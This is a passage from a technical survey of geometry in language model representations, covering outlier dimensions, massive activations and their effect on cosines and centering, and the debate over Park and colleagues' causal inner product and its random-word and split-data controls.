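| StableLM-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
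| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |

In the first five models, the outliers favour common words. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12b predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. With the outliers deleted, it predicted a wider range of words than usual, 11,116 instead of 7,504. (BERT seems to behave differently: Puccetti and colleagues saw it predict *more* common words after the deletion.)

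The outliers add about as much to the score of "the" when Pythia-12b predicts "States", correctly or incorrectly, as when it predicts "the". When the model predicts "States", the other 5,084 coordinates outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant that raises the scores of common words in every context.

A coordinate can dominate the cosine without affecting the predictions if every token's unembedding vector has the same entry there, because even an enormous value then shifts all scores equally. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, the outliers' contributions to the words they favour sum to about zero, which fits the tiny effect of deleting them.

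### Reading a task from one coordinate

An outlier dimension can also carry information that differs between texts. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as telling positive from negative film reviews. For each model and task, they took the coordinate with the largest variance and classified sentences by whether its value was above a threshold.

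In GPT-2, this gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the whole vector. On film reviews the difference was 0.1 percentage points. Average accuracy fell much more in BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa, from 88.2% to 71.2%.

They also report that coordinates with more variance classify better. This may be partly because they tried only thresholds spaced 0.5 apart. That spacing is fine for GPT-2's largest outlier, whose standard deviation is about 59, but very coarse for a coordinate that varies by less than 0.5. The result does show that deleting an outlier from a fine-tuned model can delete the concept under study, but not that GPT-2 stored sentiment in that outlier before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning may have put the information there.

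### Why some deletions did so little

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates which dominate the cosine in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet have almost no influence on predictions, which seems to contradict the results above. The experiments differ in what they deleted and where:

| Study | Set to zero | Layers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | two coordinates | all 12 layers of BERT-base | loss 2.30 → 4.53 |
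| Kovaleva and colleagues | the same two | last two layers of BERT-base | loss 2.30 → 2.67 |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | one coordinate | last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet | almost none |
| Macocco and colleagues | 36 coordinates | last layer of Pythia-12b | accuracy 43.0% → 34.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | massive activations only | layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B | perplexity 4.88 → 5,729 |

Much of the difference comes from which layers are changed. A change in an early layer affects everything computed after it, but only the prediction step follows the last layer. Kovaleva and colleagues found that deleting BERT's outliers in the last layer alone did little harm, but the loss grew as they included earlier layers. Studies of XLNet show the same contrast, with the loss rising from 5.2 to 8.4 when two coordinates were deleted in all layers.

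Deleting a coordinate in every layer also prevents the model from restoring it. In BERT, each layer normalisation adds its own constant, so a coordinate set to zero in layer 4 can become large again in layer 5.

The number of coordinates matters too. Macocco and colleagues found large effects in the last layer, but they deleted up to 38 coordinates together and used different models. GPT-2's loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2 when Kovaleva and colleagues removed what the feed-forward part of every layer writes to one coordinate. With six coordinates, perplexity rose more than 300-fold.

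Setting a value to zero also removes both its constant part and its variation between texts. Only the experiment with averages separates the two, and for massive activations it showed that the constant part matters. The large effects of deleting outlier dimensions therefore don't measure how much information those coordinates hold about a text.

### Artefact or function

Massive activations are essential in models that have them, but a good model may not need to develop them. Sun and colleagues' GPT-2 with extra keys and values had none, though it was a small model. Massive activations are also less closely linked to attention sinks than they first seemed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a change to training that suppresses massive activations while the sinks persist, and Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, cites a change to softmax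 that removes the sinks but not the massive activations.

The sinks themselves seem to be useful. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing them completely made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it.

Vemula tested one version of the view that massive activations are an artefact. The residual stream is both the model's working memory and the vector it uses to make predictions. If massive activations are a workaround for the conflict between these two roles, a model with a separate stream for its output should not need them. Vemula trained models with a scratch stream and a protected stream. Every layer can write to the scratch stream and erase from it, but can only add to the protected stream, and the model makes its predictions from the protected stream alone.

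An outlier still appeared in the protected stream. In a model with 290 million parameters, it was in the same coordinate as in the scratch stream, and it was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on average over all tokens. Making the penalty for adding to the protected stream six times stronger raised this ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the activations are probably functional, because the model rebuilds them wherever it reads its answer.

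The design allows a simpler explanation. The protected stream is a running sum of copies of the scratch stream, and the map that makes the copies starts as the identity, so an outlier in the scratch stream will reach the protected one unless training filters it out. Attention also reads mostly from the scratch stream, so a model that needs massive activations for its attention sinks would still need them there.

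The outliers were also mild. The largest coordinate in the protected stream was on average 7 times the size of the median one, compared with 28 times in a standard model of the same size. The standard model's largest coordinate was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. Vemula trained one model per setting, and the 290-million-parameter models predicted text worse than the 160-million-parameter ones, with a perplexity of about 56 versus 41. The test makes it less likely that an extra output channel alone will remove the outliers, but it provides little evidence about whether models need them.

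### Deleting, keeping or rescaling an outlier dimension

Whether a large coordinate varies with the concept matters more for geometry than why it is large. Suppose two difference vectors are (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1), where the first coordinate is an outlier dimension. Their cosine is 0.998, but it drops to 0 if we delete the outlier. If we instead divide the outlier by 20, the vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.5.

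Which of these numbers is correct depends on what the first coordinate represents. If it carries part of both concepts, as it could in the fine-tuned GPT-2, deleting it removes a real similarity. Keeping it creates a false similarity if it reflects how common the words are. This is a serious possibility because the work on BERT and on last-layer outliers connects these coordinates with word frequency. Pairs balanced by frequency, as in the worked example, can distinguish the two cases, but the choice of scaling can't.

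Centering is less risky than deletion. It stops the constant that favours common words in the last layer from affecting the angles, but keeps any information about a particular text. A researcher can also apply it to a copy of the activations, so that the model still runs with the values it needs.

### Including or excluding the first token

Centering can go wrong when the data include massive activations. The invented cloud has 1,000 coordinates, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Now suppose that each text has 100 tokens and that the first token of every text has a value of 1,000 in coordinate 1.

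The average of coordinate 1 rises from 0 to 10, although 99 of every 100 tokens have values near zero there. The coordinate's variance rises from 1 to about 9,900, or 91% of the total, so the leading principal direction only separates first tokens from the rest. The participation ratio falls from 1,000 to 1.2. The formula for the spread of chance cosines would give 0.91, but the spread among ordinary tokens is still 0.03.

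Centering on this average moves every ordinary token to about −10 in coordinate 1. This shared offset gives pairs of ordinary tokens an expected cosine of 100/(100 + 1,000), or 0.09. In texts of 20 tokens, the average is 50 and the expected cosine is 0.71. Centering is meant to remove a shared offset, but here it adds one, and the effect is worst for the short texts that researchers often use to study concepts.

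Standardisation avoids most of this offset, but with 100-token texts it divides coordinate 1 by about 100, which nearly erases any concept that ordinary tokens encode there.

Averages over whole texts are even more sensitive. Suppose a dataset's happy texts have 20 tokens each and its sad texts have 25, but the groups don't otherwise differ. The first token contributes 50 to coordinate 1 of each happy average and 40 to each sad one, so the happiness vector has a value of 10 there. With 100 texts per group, random variation contributes a component of length only about 1. If the texts for an unrelated concept have the same difference in length, the cosine between the two concept vectors will be about 0.99.

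Real models resemble this invented case. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, collected activations from the middle layers of ten models on texts of at most 128 tokens. The leading principal direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token reduced that direction's share from 97% to 3%.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token, so dropping that token is not always enough. A more general filter drops any token whose vector is much longer than usual. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on activations for a published set of Qwen autoencoders. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations and almost eliminated the distortion they were measuring.

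That distortion affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to search for concept directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers often judge it by how much of the activations' variance it reproduces. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the leading direction.

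The features were also unstable. In the models with the most dominant leading directions, about 47 of the 50 features that mattered most for predictions had no close match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Different runs rebuilt the leading direction from different mixtures of features. Removing that direction before training the autoencoder, and adding it back before the language model continued, raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

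The size of the problem depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the leading direction accounted for 93–94% of the variance in layers 3 and 12 but only 11% in the last layer. This fits the finding that massive activations shrink towards the end of the network. In the last layer, outlier dimensions are the greater concern.

Some experiments run the model on single words, so every word is a first token. If a researcher feeds GPT-2 "king" and "queen" separately, each word has the massive activations. In most layers the cosine between their hidden states will be close to 1, as it is for any two first tokens, so it is not evidence that the model represents the words as related. Putting another token in front of each word moves the massive activations onto that token, which the researcher can then discard.

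## Are independent concepts orthogonal? The causal inner product and its controls

The cosine between two concepts depends on whether an outlier dimension is kept, shrunk or deleted, and the activations alone don't determine which value to trust. Park and colleagues proposed a way to choose at the end of the network, where activations turn into predictions. They use a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be orthogonal, and they reported that most such concepts in a large model nearly are. Critics then obtained similar right angles for categories made of random words.

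### Why predictions leave the angles open

As mentioned earlier, stretching the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and shifting them by a constant vector $\beta$ doesn't change the model's probabilities, as long as the last activations undergo the opposite stretch, $A^{-\top}$. The reason is that the new score of token $y$ is

$$A^{-\top}\lambda(x)\cdot\big(A\gamma(y)+\beta\big) = \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y) + \lambda(x)\cdot A^{-1}\beta$$

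The first term on the right is the old score. The other term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax.

In the earlier example, the activation (2, 1) gave "queen" at (1, 1) a score of 3 and "king" at (1, −1) a score of 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of both words by three and add 5, they become (8, 1) and (8, −1). If we also divide the activation's first coordinate by three, the scores become 6.33 and 4.33. The gap is still 2, so the ratio of the two words' probabilities is unchanged, but the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.97.

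The training loss depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it is the same for all such versions of the model. Other parts of training, such as the random initial weights, may still favour some versions. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as equivalent. If models with identical predictions count as equivalent, ordinary angles between unembedding vectors have no meaning.

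### Measuring angles with the inverse covariance

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Gender and language are separable because all four combinations exist, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't switch to both languages at once. A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

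This definition alone is easy to satisfy, because any linearly independent vectors are orthogonal under some inner product, whatever they represent. Park and colleagues' experiments involve 27 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, where 27 vectors can easily be linearly independent. The claim is informative only if something other than the concepts themselves determines the inner product.

Their solution uses the whole vocabulary. Each concept $W$ has two vectors. The difference vector $\gamma_W$, such as "queen" minus "king", measures the concept, because its dot product with the activation gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to scale. Adding the second vector, $\lambda_W$, to the activation raises those odds without changing the odds for any separable concept $Z$, which requires $\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_Z = 0$.

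An inner product of $u$ and $v$ can be written as $u^\top M v$ for some matrix $M$. If it is causal, then $\gamma_W^\top M\gamma_Z = 0$ for every concept $Z$ separable from $W$, so $M\gamma_W$, like $\lambda_W$, has zero dot product with every such $\gamma_Z$. Park and colleagues prove that, given enough separable concepts, $M\gamma_W$ and $\lambda_W$ are the same up to scale.

They then assume that the score of a randomly chosen token on one concept, $\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$, is uncorrelated with its score on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, reveals little about its gender. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, the assumption becomes

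$$\lambda_W^\top\Sigma\,\lambda_Z = \gamma_W^\top M\Sigma M\,\gamma_Z = 0$$

If $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, then $M\Sigma M$ is also $\Sigma^{-1}$, and this condition is identical to the one for orthogonality. The resulting inner product is

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$$

This gives the same angles as whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary cosines.

Four invented words show the effect. Let king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0), roi = (1, 1) and reine = (2, 1). The gender difference is (1, 0), the language difference is (1, 1), and their ordinary cosine is 0.71. For these four words,

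$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -4\\ -4 & 8\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $\Sigma^{-1}$ by the language difference (1, 1) gives (0, 4), whose dot product with the gender difference (1, 0) is zero, so gender and language are orthogonal under the causal inner product. The writing vector for gender is $\Sigma^{-1}$ times (1, 0), or (4, −4). Adding a tenth of it to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 0.4 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Adding (0.4, 0), along the gender difference, would raise both by 0.4.

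Angles measured this way no longer depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ changes $\Sigma$ to $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the change in $\Sigma$ cancels the change in the vectors. Shifting the origin has no effect because covariance doesn't depend on the mean.

However, the conditions leave one free scale per dimension. Park and colleagues set every scale to 1, which gives the inverse covariance, but say they have no principle for fixing the scales. Other scales would keep the concepts that define the axes orthogonal but change the remaining angles. For example, if gender and language are orthogonal and equally long, their sum lies 45 degrees from gender, but if language is three times as long, the sum lies 72 degrees from gender.

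The result also depends on which words are in the vocabulary. Without "reine", the inverse covariance of the other three words would give gender and language a cosine of 0.5, because whitening turns any triangle in two dimensions into an equilateral one. With all four words, whitening turns any parallelogram into a square. So in this small example, the right angle provides no information beyond the fact that the words form a parallelogram.

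### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from a published set of word analogies, four were translations between languages, and one was the difference between common and rare synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each had between 4 and 63 word pairs. They could use only words that are single tokens, which excludes "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". Tokens with several uses also add noise. For example, the French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary".

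They estimated each concept's direction as the average of its pair differences, leaving out the pair under test. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the true pairs aligned with this direction much better than 100,000 random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Random pairs are a weaker control than the shuffled pairs of Fournier and colleagues, because they don't rule out that the alignment comes from a general difference between, say, countries and capitals.

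Park and colleagues then computed the causal inner product between every pair of concept vectors. Most values were close to zero, and the larger ones formed blocks, mainly among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while English and German have their own.

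The values near zero are weak evidence. In 4,096 whitened dimensions, two unrelated vectors have a typical cosine of only 0.016, so we would expect near-orthogonality even if the concept vectors had no relation to each other or to meaning.

The blocks are more informative, but shared words could account for part of them. The steps from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" both subtract "accept", and in the worked example this alone gave random vectors a cosine of 0.5. The same could happen with languages. English→French had a high causal inner product with French→German and French→Spanish, but was nearly orthogonal to German→Spanish, which does not involve French. Real language directions would produce this pattern, but so would random vectors if the lists share French words. The size of this effect depends on how many words the lists share.

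Park and colleagues also compared the causal inner product with the ordinary one. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were already close to orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. The causal inner product mainly helped with the difference between common and rare words, which had large ordinary inner products with many unrelated concepts and much smaller causal ones. This fits the earlier finding that word frequency occupies a few leading directions of word vectors, since whitening shrinks those directions.

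In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning, but the causal one did. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin matters more in this model because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. But shifting the origin doesn't change difference vectors, so this can't be the whole explanation. Unequal variance is a more likely cause.

Another test checks whether token scores on two separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. With $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, this correlation equals the causal cosine between their concept vectors, so the test repeats the previous result and adds no independent evidence.

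The other test is an intervention. Park and colleagues took 15 prompts, such as "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king", and added the writing vector for gender to the last activation at increasing strengths. As the strength increased, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five, while the odds of "King" over "king" stayed constant. Only the prediction step follows the last activation, so no layer of the network processes the change, and the log-odds of "King" over "king" change by exactly the strength of the intervention times the causal inner product between gender and the step from "king" to "King". The test therefore confirms only that this inner product is small for actual words.

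A probe test adds evidence from real text. The French→Spanish vector, built only from unembedding vectors, separated activations from French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender vector did not. This supports a linear representation of language, but the test does not depend on the choice of inner product because it takes plain dot products between activations and unembedding differences.

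### Animals, mammals and birds

Gender has natural pairs of words, but "animal" has no opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) extends the method to such categories. Adding the animal vector to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". The log-odds change by the dot product of the animal vector with "dog" minus "cat", so this product must be zero, and every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. With a suitable origin, all other words have a dot product of zero.

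Park and colleagues also set the square of the vector's length equal to the common value, so "animal" has a definite length as well as a direction. This lets them add and subtract concepts. They expect trained models to satisfy these conditions only approximately.

Their main prediction concerns hierarchies. Increasing "animal" should not make mammals more likely relative to birds, so the animal vector should be orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It should also be orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal". For example, animal = (2, 0) and mammal = (2, 1) satisfy this second condition, because the step between them is (0, 1). The parent vector (animal) and the child vector (mammal) are not orthogonal to each other. Their cosine is the parent's length divided by the child's, which is 0.89 in this example.

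A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish then forms a polytope, a flat-faced solid with one corner for each alternative. Four categories form a tetrahedron.

To test this, Park and colleagues whitened Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors and took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they used some of its words to estimate a direction along which the category's words have similar values that are far from zero. They then measured where the remaining words fell along that direction, on a scale where 1 means full membership and 0 means none.

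For most noun categories, the held-out words had values near 1 and random words near 0. This pattern disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors so that each token received another token's vector. The fitting method alone therefore does not explain the result, and the model's unembedding places words of the same category together.

The method covers only categories of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method can't represent that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, because his name takes more than one token. The paper also extends the study of hierarchies to the middle layers. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the causal inner product without changing it.

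### Emotions, nonsense and untrained matrices

The critique first appeared in a short post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, added another control and mathematical arguments. Both posts use Park and colleagues' code to test categories that should not show the predicted structure.

One control used six emotions, with a list of words from ChatGPT for each. Joy and sadness are opposites, so the critics expected joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction, but in the plot they clustered around zero. Another control used five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, including one with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". These categories gave the same right angles as animals and mammals, and their words also formed the corners of a polytope.

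The longer post then replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The animal categories again showed right angles and polytopes, so plots like these can't show that the geometry develops during training.

A reader commenting on the post gave one reason the plots look alike. The original plot shows mammal words along axes for "animal" and "mammal", but Park and colleagues estimated both axes from word lists that included those same words. The reader pointed out that the words would have high values on both axes regardless of their meaning, and that the nonsense plot has the same problem.

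To calculate the size of this effect for plain averages, suppose that whitened vectors have 2,048 coordinates, as in Gemma-2B, each with variance 1, and that a category consists of 100 random words. Each word contributes a hundredth of its own squared length to its dot product with the average. Dividing by the length of the average puts the category's words $\sqrt{2048/100}$, or about 4.5, standard deviations above zero along the category's axis. Random words outside the category are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. On a plot, the random category would look like a well-separated concept, and we would need held-out words to see that it isn't one.

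The polytopes have a similar explanation. In a high-dimensional space, the averages of three random groups will almost always form a triangle, and the averages of four will almost always form a tetrahedron. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that it would take an enormous number of categories before one was likely to fall inside the polytope formed by the others.

### Which right angles chance predicts

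The critique gives two general arguments for why the right angles are unsurprising. The first is that whitening can make all the token vectors mutually orthogonal if the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. The predicted relations then hold for any hierarchy we invent.

The post's example has six tokens, a to f, which whitening turns into six perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs". The blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3, which has a dot product of 1/3 with each blegg, zero with every other token, and a squared length of 1/3, as the definition requires. Suppose one kind of blegg, the "lant", contains only token a. The step from blegg to lant is a − (a + b + c)/3, and its dot product with the blegg vector is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The right angle follows from the arithmetic of averages, although the category is meaningless. (Centering the tokens first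 makes exact right angles between all six impossible, but it leaves them equally far apart, and the parent-child relation still holds.)

Real vocabularies are much larger than this. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of them orthogonal. Here the critics rely on the other argument, that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The typical cosine between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is about 0.02.

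A calculation with plain averages of unrelated words shows that the two arguments lead to different predictions. The middle column assumes that the concept vectors are independent random vectors of the same length. The last column assumes that the child's words are also in the parent's list, as they are in WordNet.

| Predicted right angle | Independent random vectors | Random words, child's list inside parent's |
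|---|---|---|
| "animal" and the step from "mammal" to "bird" | 0 | 0 |
| the step from "plant" to "animal" and the step from "mammal" to "bird" | 0 | 0 |
| "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal" | −0.71 | 0 |
| the step from "organism" to "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal" | −0.5 | 0 |

High dimensionality explains only the first two rows. The other rows compare vectors that share a term, which makes the expected cosine negative unless the child's word list overlaps with the parent's. When the lists overlap, random words satisfy all four predictions.

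Whitening makes a cosine near zero less surprising because it narrows the range of chance cosines, from 0.16 to 0.03 for the stretched cloud in the worked example. Unrelated concepts are therefore closer to right angles under the causal inner product than under the ordinary one, whether or not the inverse covariance has anything to do with causality. To separate this effect from any causal one, a researcher has to compare the real covariance with a randomised one, as a later study did.

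The untrained-matrix control shows that overlapping word lists and high dimensionality are enough to produce the pattern. It does not isolate the effect of whitening, because its random vectors already have nearly equal variance in every direction before whitening.

### Park's reply and the split-data test

Park, the lead author of both papers, replied that the emotion plot used only the directions for sadness and for all emotions, without a vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, far from a right angle. So the control does not show that the method makes opposites orthogonal.

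However, the critics expected a negative cosine, and 0.22 is positive and about ten times the typical chance value. A positive cosine is plausible because the method centers vectors on the average of the whole vocabulary, and joy and sadness have a lot in common compared with "toaster" or "France". Opposite emotions may have opposite vectors only when the origin is the average of the emotions.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked adequate baselines and described those added in the revised paper. One baseline assigned each category a random parent. The cosine between the parent and the step to its child was then not zero, so high dimensionality cannot be the full explanation. This result agrees with the third row of the table.

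The other baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors but kept the word lists, so each parent's list still contained all of its child's words. The right angles remained, and Park concluded that overlap between the lists is enough to produce orthogonality, as the critics' blegg example implies.

To remove the overlap, Park and colleagues split the words so that the parent and child estimates used different ones. The orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. The shuffled result is expected, because random parents and children without common words have a dot product near zero, which makes the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child negative. For plain averages, this cosine is −0.58 if the child's estimate uses half as many words as the parent's, and −0.30 if it uses a tenth as many.

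The split-data test is the best evidence in this dispute that the geometry reflects meaning. If each animal word is the sum of a part shared by all animals and a part of its own, two separate halves of the animal list have similar averages, so it makes little difference which half the parent's estimate uses. Shuffled words share nothing, so their averages are unrelated. The test therefore shows that words in a real category have a substantial part in common, which the held-out words had also shown.

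It is less clear that the right angle adds anything to this. If each of the parent's words belongs to exactly one child, and every concept vector is the plain average of its word vectors, then the parent is the average of its children weighted by word count. With the same weights, the steps from the parent to its children sum to zero, so their dot products with the parent average exactly zero, whatever the vectors are. Individual children could still deviate, and Park and colleagues' estimates are not plain averages, but most clustered data would roughly satisfy the prediction.

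The critique holds for polytopes. Park replied that the paper's contribution there was to define concept vectors with a length, and that polytopes follow naturally from this. In theory, the words of each category should sit at its corner, but he acknowledged that in practice they are somewhat dispersed. A triangle or tetrahedron is not evidence for a concept, but held-out words concentrated at its corners would be.

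*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead attributes the hierarchy to how often words appear near one another in text. In word2vec vectors, the leading principal directions separate the broad branches of WordNet, and later ones separate finer branches. The same pattern appears in language models. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. The match between these directions and the taxonomy is an empirical finding, but the right angles between successive splits follow from the method, since principal directions are perpendicular by definition. Whitening would hide part of this structure because it equalizes variance, and the broad splits have more variance than the fine ones.

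### From unembedding vectors to sparse autoencoders

Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last activation and the unembedding, but others have applied it to the middle of the network. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder in which each general feature, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder for special cases, such as "corgi". The small autoencoder runs only if the general feature is active, and its output is added to the general feature's vector, like the step from a parent concept to its child.

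Muchane and colleagues trained it on one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. They reported that it reconstructed activations better than a standard sparse autoencoder and that its features were at least as interpretable. This shows that the parent-plus-child structure is useful, but it does not test for right angles. They scaled each activation to length 1 without whitening it, and kept the mean offset because subtracting the mean made training less stable.

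Their training objective does include a penalty that pushes the vector that reads one feature from the activation to be orthogonal to the vector that writes another feature back. They are unsure whether it makes the features combine more cleanly, though it did reduce the number of features the model never used. The penalty does not require the writing vectors of different features to be orthogonal to one another.

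### Readable features can point the same way

The fact that probes can read a set of features implies little about the angles between those features. In the earlier example, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" were 45 degrees apart, and two probes could still read both exactly. A theorem by Garg and colleagues extends this to a whole set of features. The writing vectors can all point in nearly the same direction, and the probes can all point in nearly the same direction as one another. Each feature's writing vector can even be almost orthogonal to its own probe.

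The proof starts with nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1, one $c_i$ for each feature and two extra ones, $a^*$ and $b^*$. It then adds a shared vector to every writing vector and a different shared vector to every probe:

$$a_i = c_i + s\,a^*,\qquad b_i = c_i + s\,b^*$$

With two features in four dimensions and $s = 3$, the writing vectors could be (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0), and the probes (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 3). Each probe has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's vector and 0 with the other's, so both features are perfectly readable. Yet the two writing vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, as do the two probes, while each writing vector has a cosine of 0.1 with its own probe. Increasing $s$ can bring the cosine between the writing vectors as close to 1 as we like.

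The shared vector is a mean offset for the concept vectors. It raises every cosine between them, just as a mean offset raises the cosines between activations, but it does not make the concepts harder to read out. For a fixed degree of alignment, the construction needs at most a constant factor more dimensions than an arrangement with nearly orthogonal features. A high cosine between two concept vectors therefore does not show that the model confuses the concepts.

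Garg and colleagues also prove that limits on length restore near-orthogonality. If no writing vector or probe is longer than $\ell$, and the probes read every feature to within an error of $\varepsilon$, then the cosine between the writing vectors of any two features is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\ell^2}{1-\varepsilon} + \sqrt{1-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\ell^4}}$$

With a maximum length of 1 and an error close to zero, this bound is zero, and each feature's writing vector must also point the same way as its probe. The bound loosens quickly as the maximum length grows. Even with no error, a maximum length of 1.1 allows a cosine of up to 0.56, and a maximum of 3.16, the length of the vectors in the example with $s = 3$, allows up to 0.995.

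The theorem is compatible with the causal inner product. In the four-dimensional example, some inner product makes the two features orthogonal, as is true for any linearly independent vectors. Under that inner product, the writing vectors and the probes coincide, just as Park and colleagues' two kinds of concept vector do under the causal inner product. The original cosine of 0.9 is still correct, because the new inner product only changes how we measure angles. The theorem does not settle whether vectors in real models are short enough for ordinary angles to reflect readability, which is an empirical question.

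## Do concept directions avoid the high-variance directions?

In a May 2026 preprint, Acharya, Habish and Dhakal tested whether the real unembedding covariance works better than a randomised one, using 17 language models and 27 concepts defined by word pairs. They found no sign that it does. This result led them to find that concept vectors taken from activations have little of their length along the directions in which unembedding vectors vary most.

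### Real covariances against randomised ones

A covariance matrix factors as $\Sigma = V\Lambda V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the principal directions and $\Lambda$ lists the variances along them. Acharya and colleagues built fake covariance matrices $Q\Lambda Q^\top$, which keep the variances but replace the directions with random perpendicular ones. In two dimensions, if the real unembedding vectors have variance 9 along the diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it, a fake has the same two variances along perpendicular axes rotated by a random angle.

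They compared the real and fake matrices on carrying a concept from one language to another, for four language pairs. Their method, Whitened Causal Alignment, rescales the vectors using the unembedding covariance. The win rates were 50.3% and 51.0%, both close to chance, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.95). If each concept counts once per model and language pair, there are 1,836 comparisons and the standard error of a win rate is about 1.2 percentage points, so a large advantage for the real directions would have been detected.

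The average of $Q\Lambda^{-1}Q^\top$ over random rotations $Q$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so for a single cosine, the fake inner product is the ordinary one, up to scale, plus noise. A method that relied on cosines and only tied with the fakes would therefore do little better than the ordinary inner product.

The result does not refute the causal inner product, because Park and colleagues designed it to make separable concepts orthogonal in the space of unembedding differences, not to move a concept between languages. Acharya and colleagues also used a slightly different matrix. Park and colleagues use the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which subtracts their mean, while Acharya and colleagues did not subtract it. The difference matters in principle because the uncentered matrix depends on the choice of origin, even though shifting the origin leaves the model's predictions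 unchanged.

The test also does not settle whether the right angles between concepts depend on the real covariance. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing this in *When Language Representations Interact*. They applied the centered causal inner product to the unembedding vectors of Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using all 28 pairings of eight European languages. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The researchers acknowledge that whitening in many dimensions can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they rely instead on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. But they did not repeat the measurement with a randomised covariance, so it remains unclear how much the real one contributes.

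### Two measures of where a vector lies

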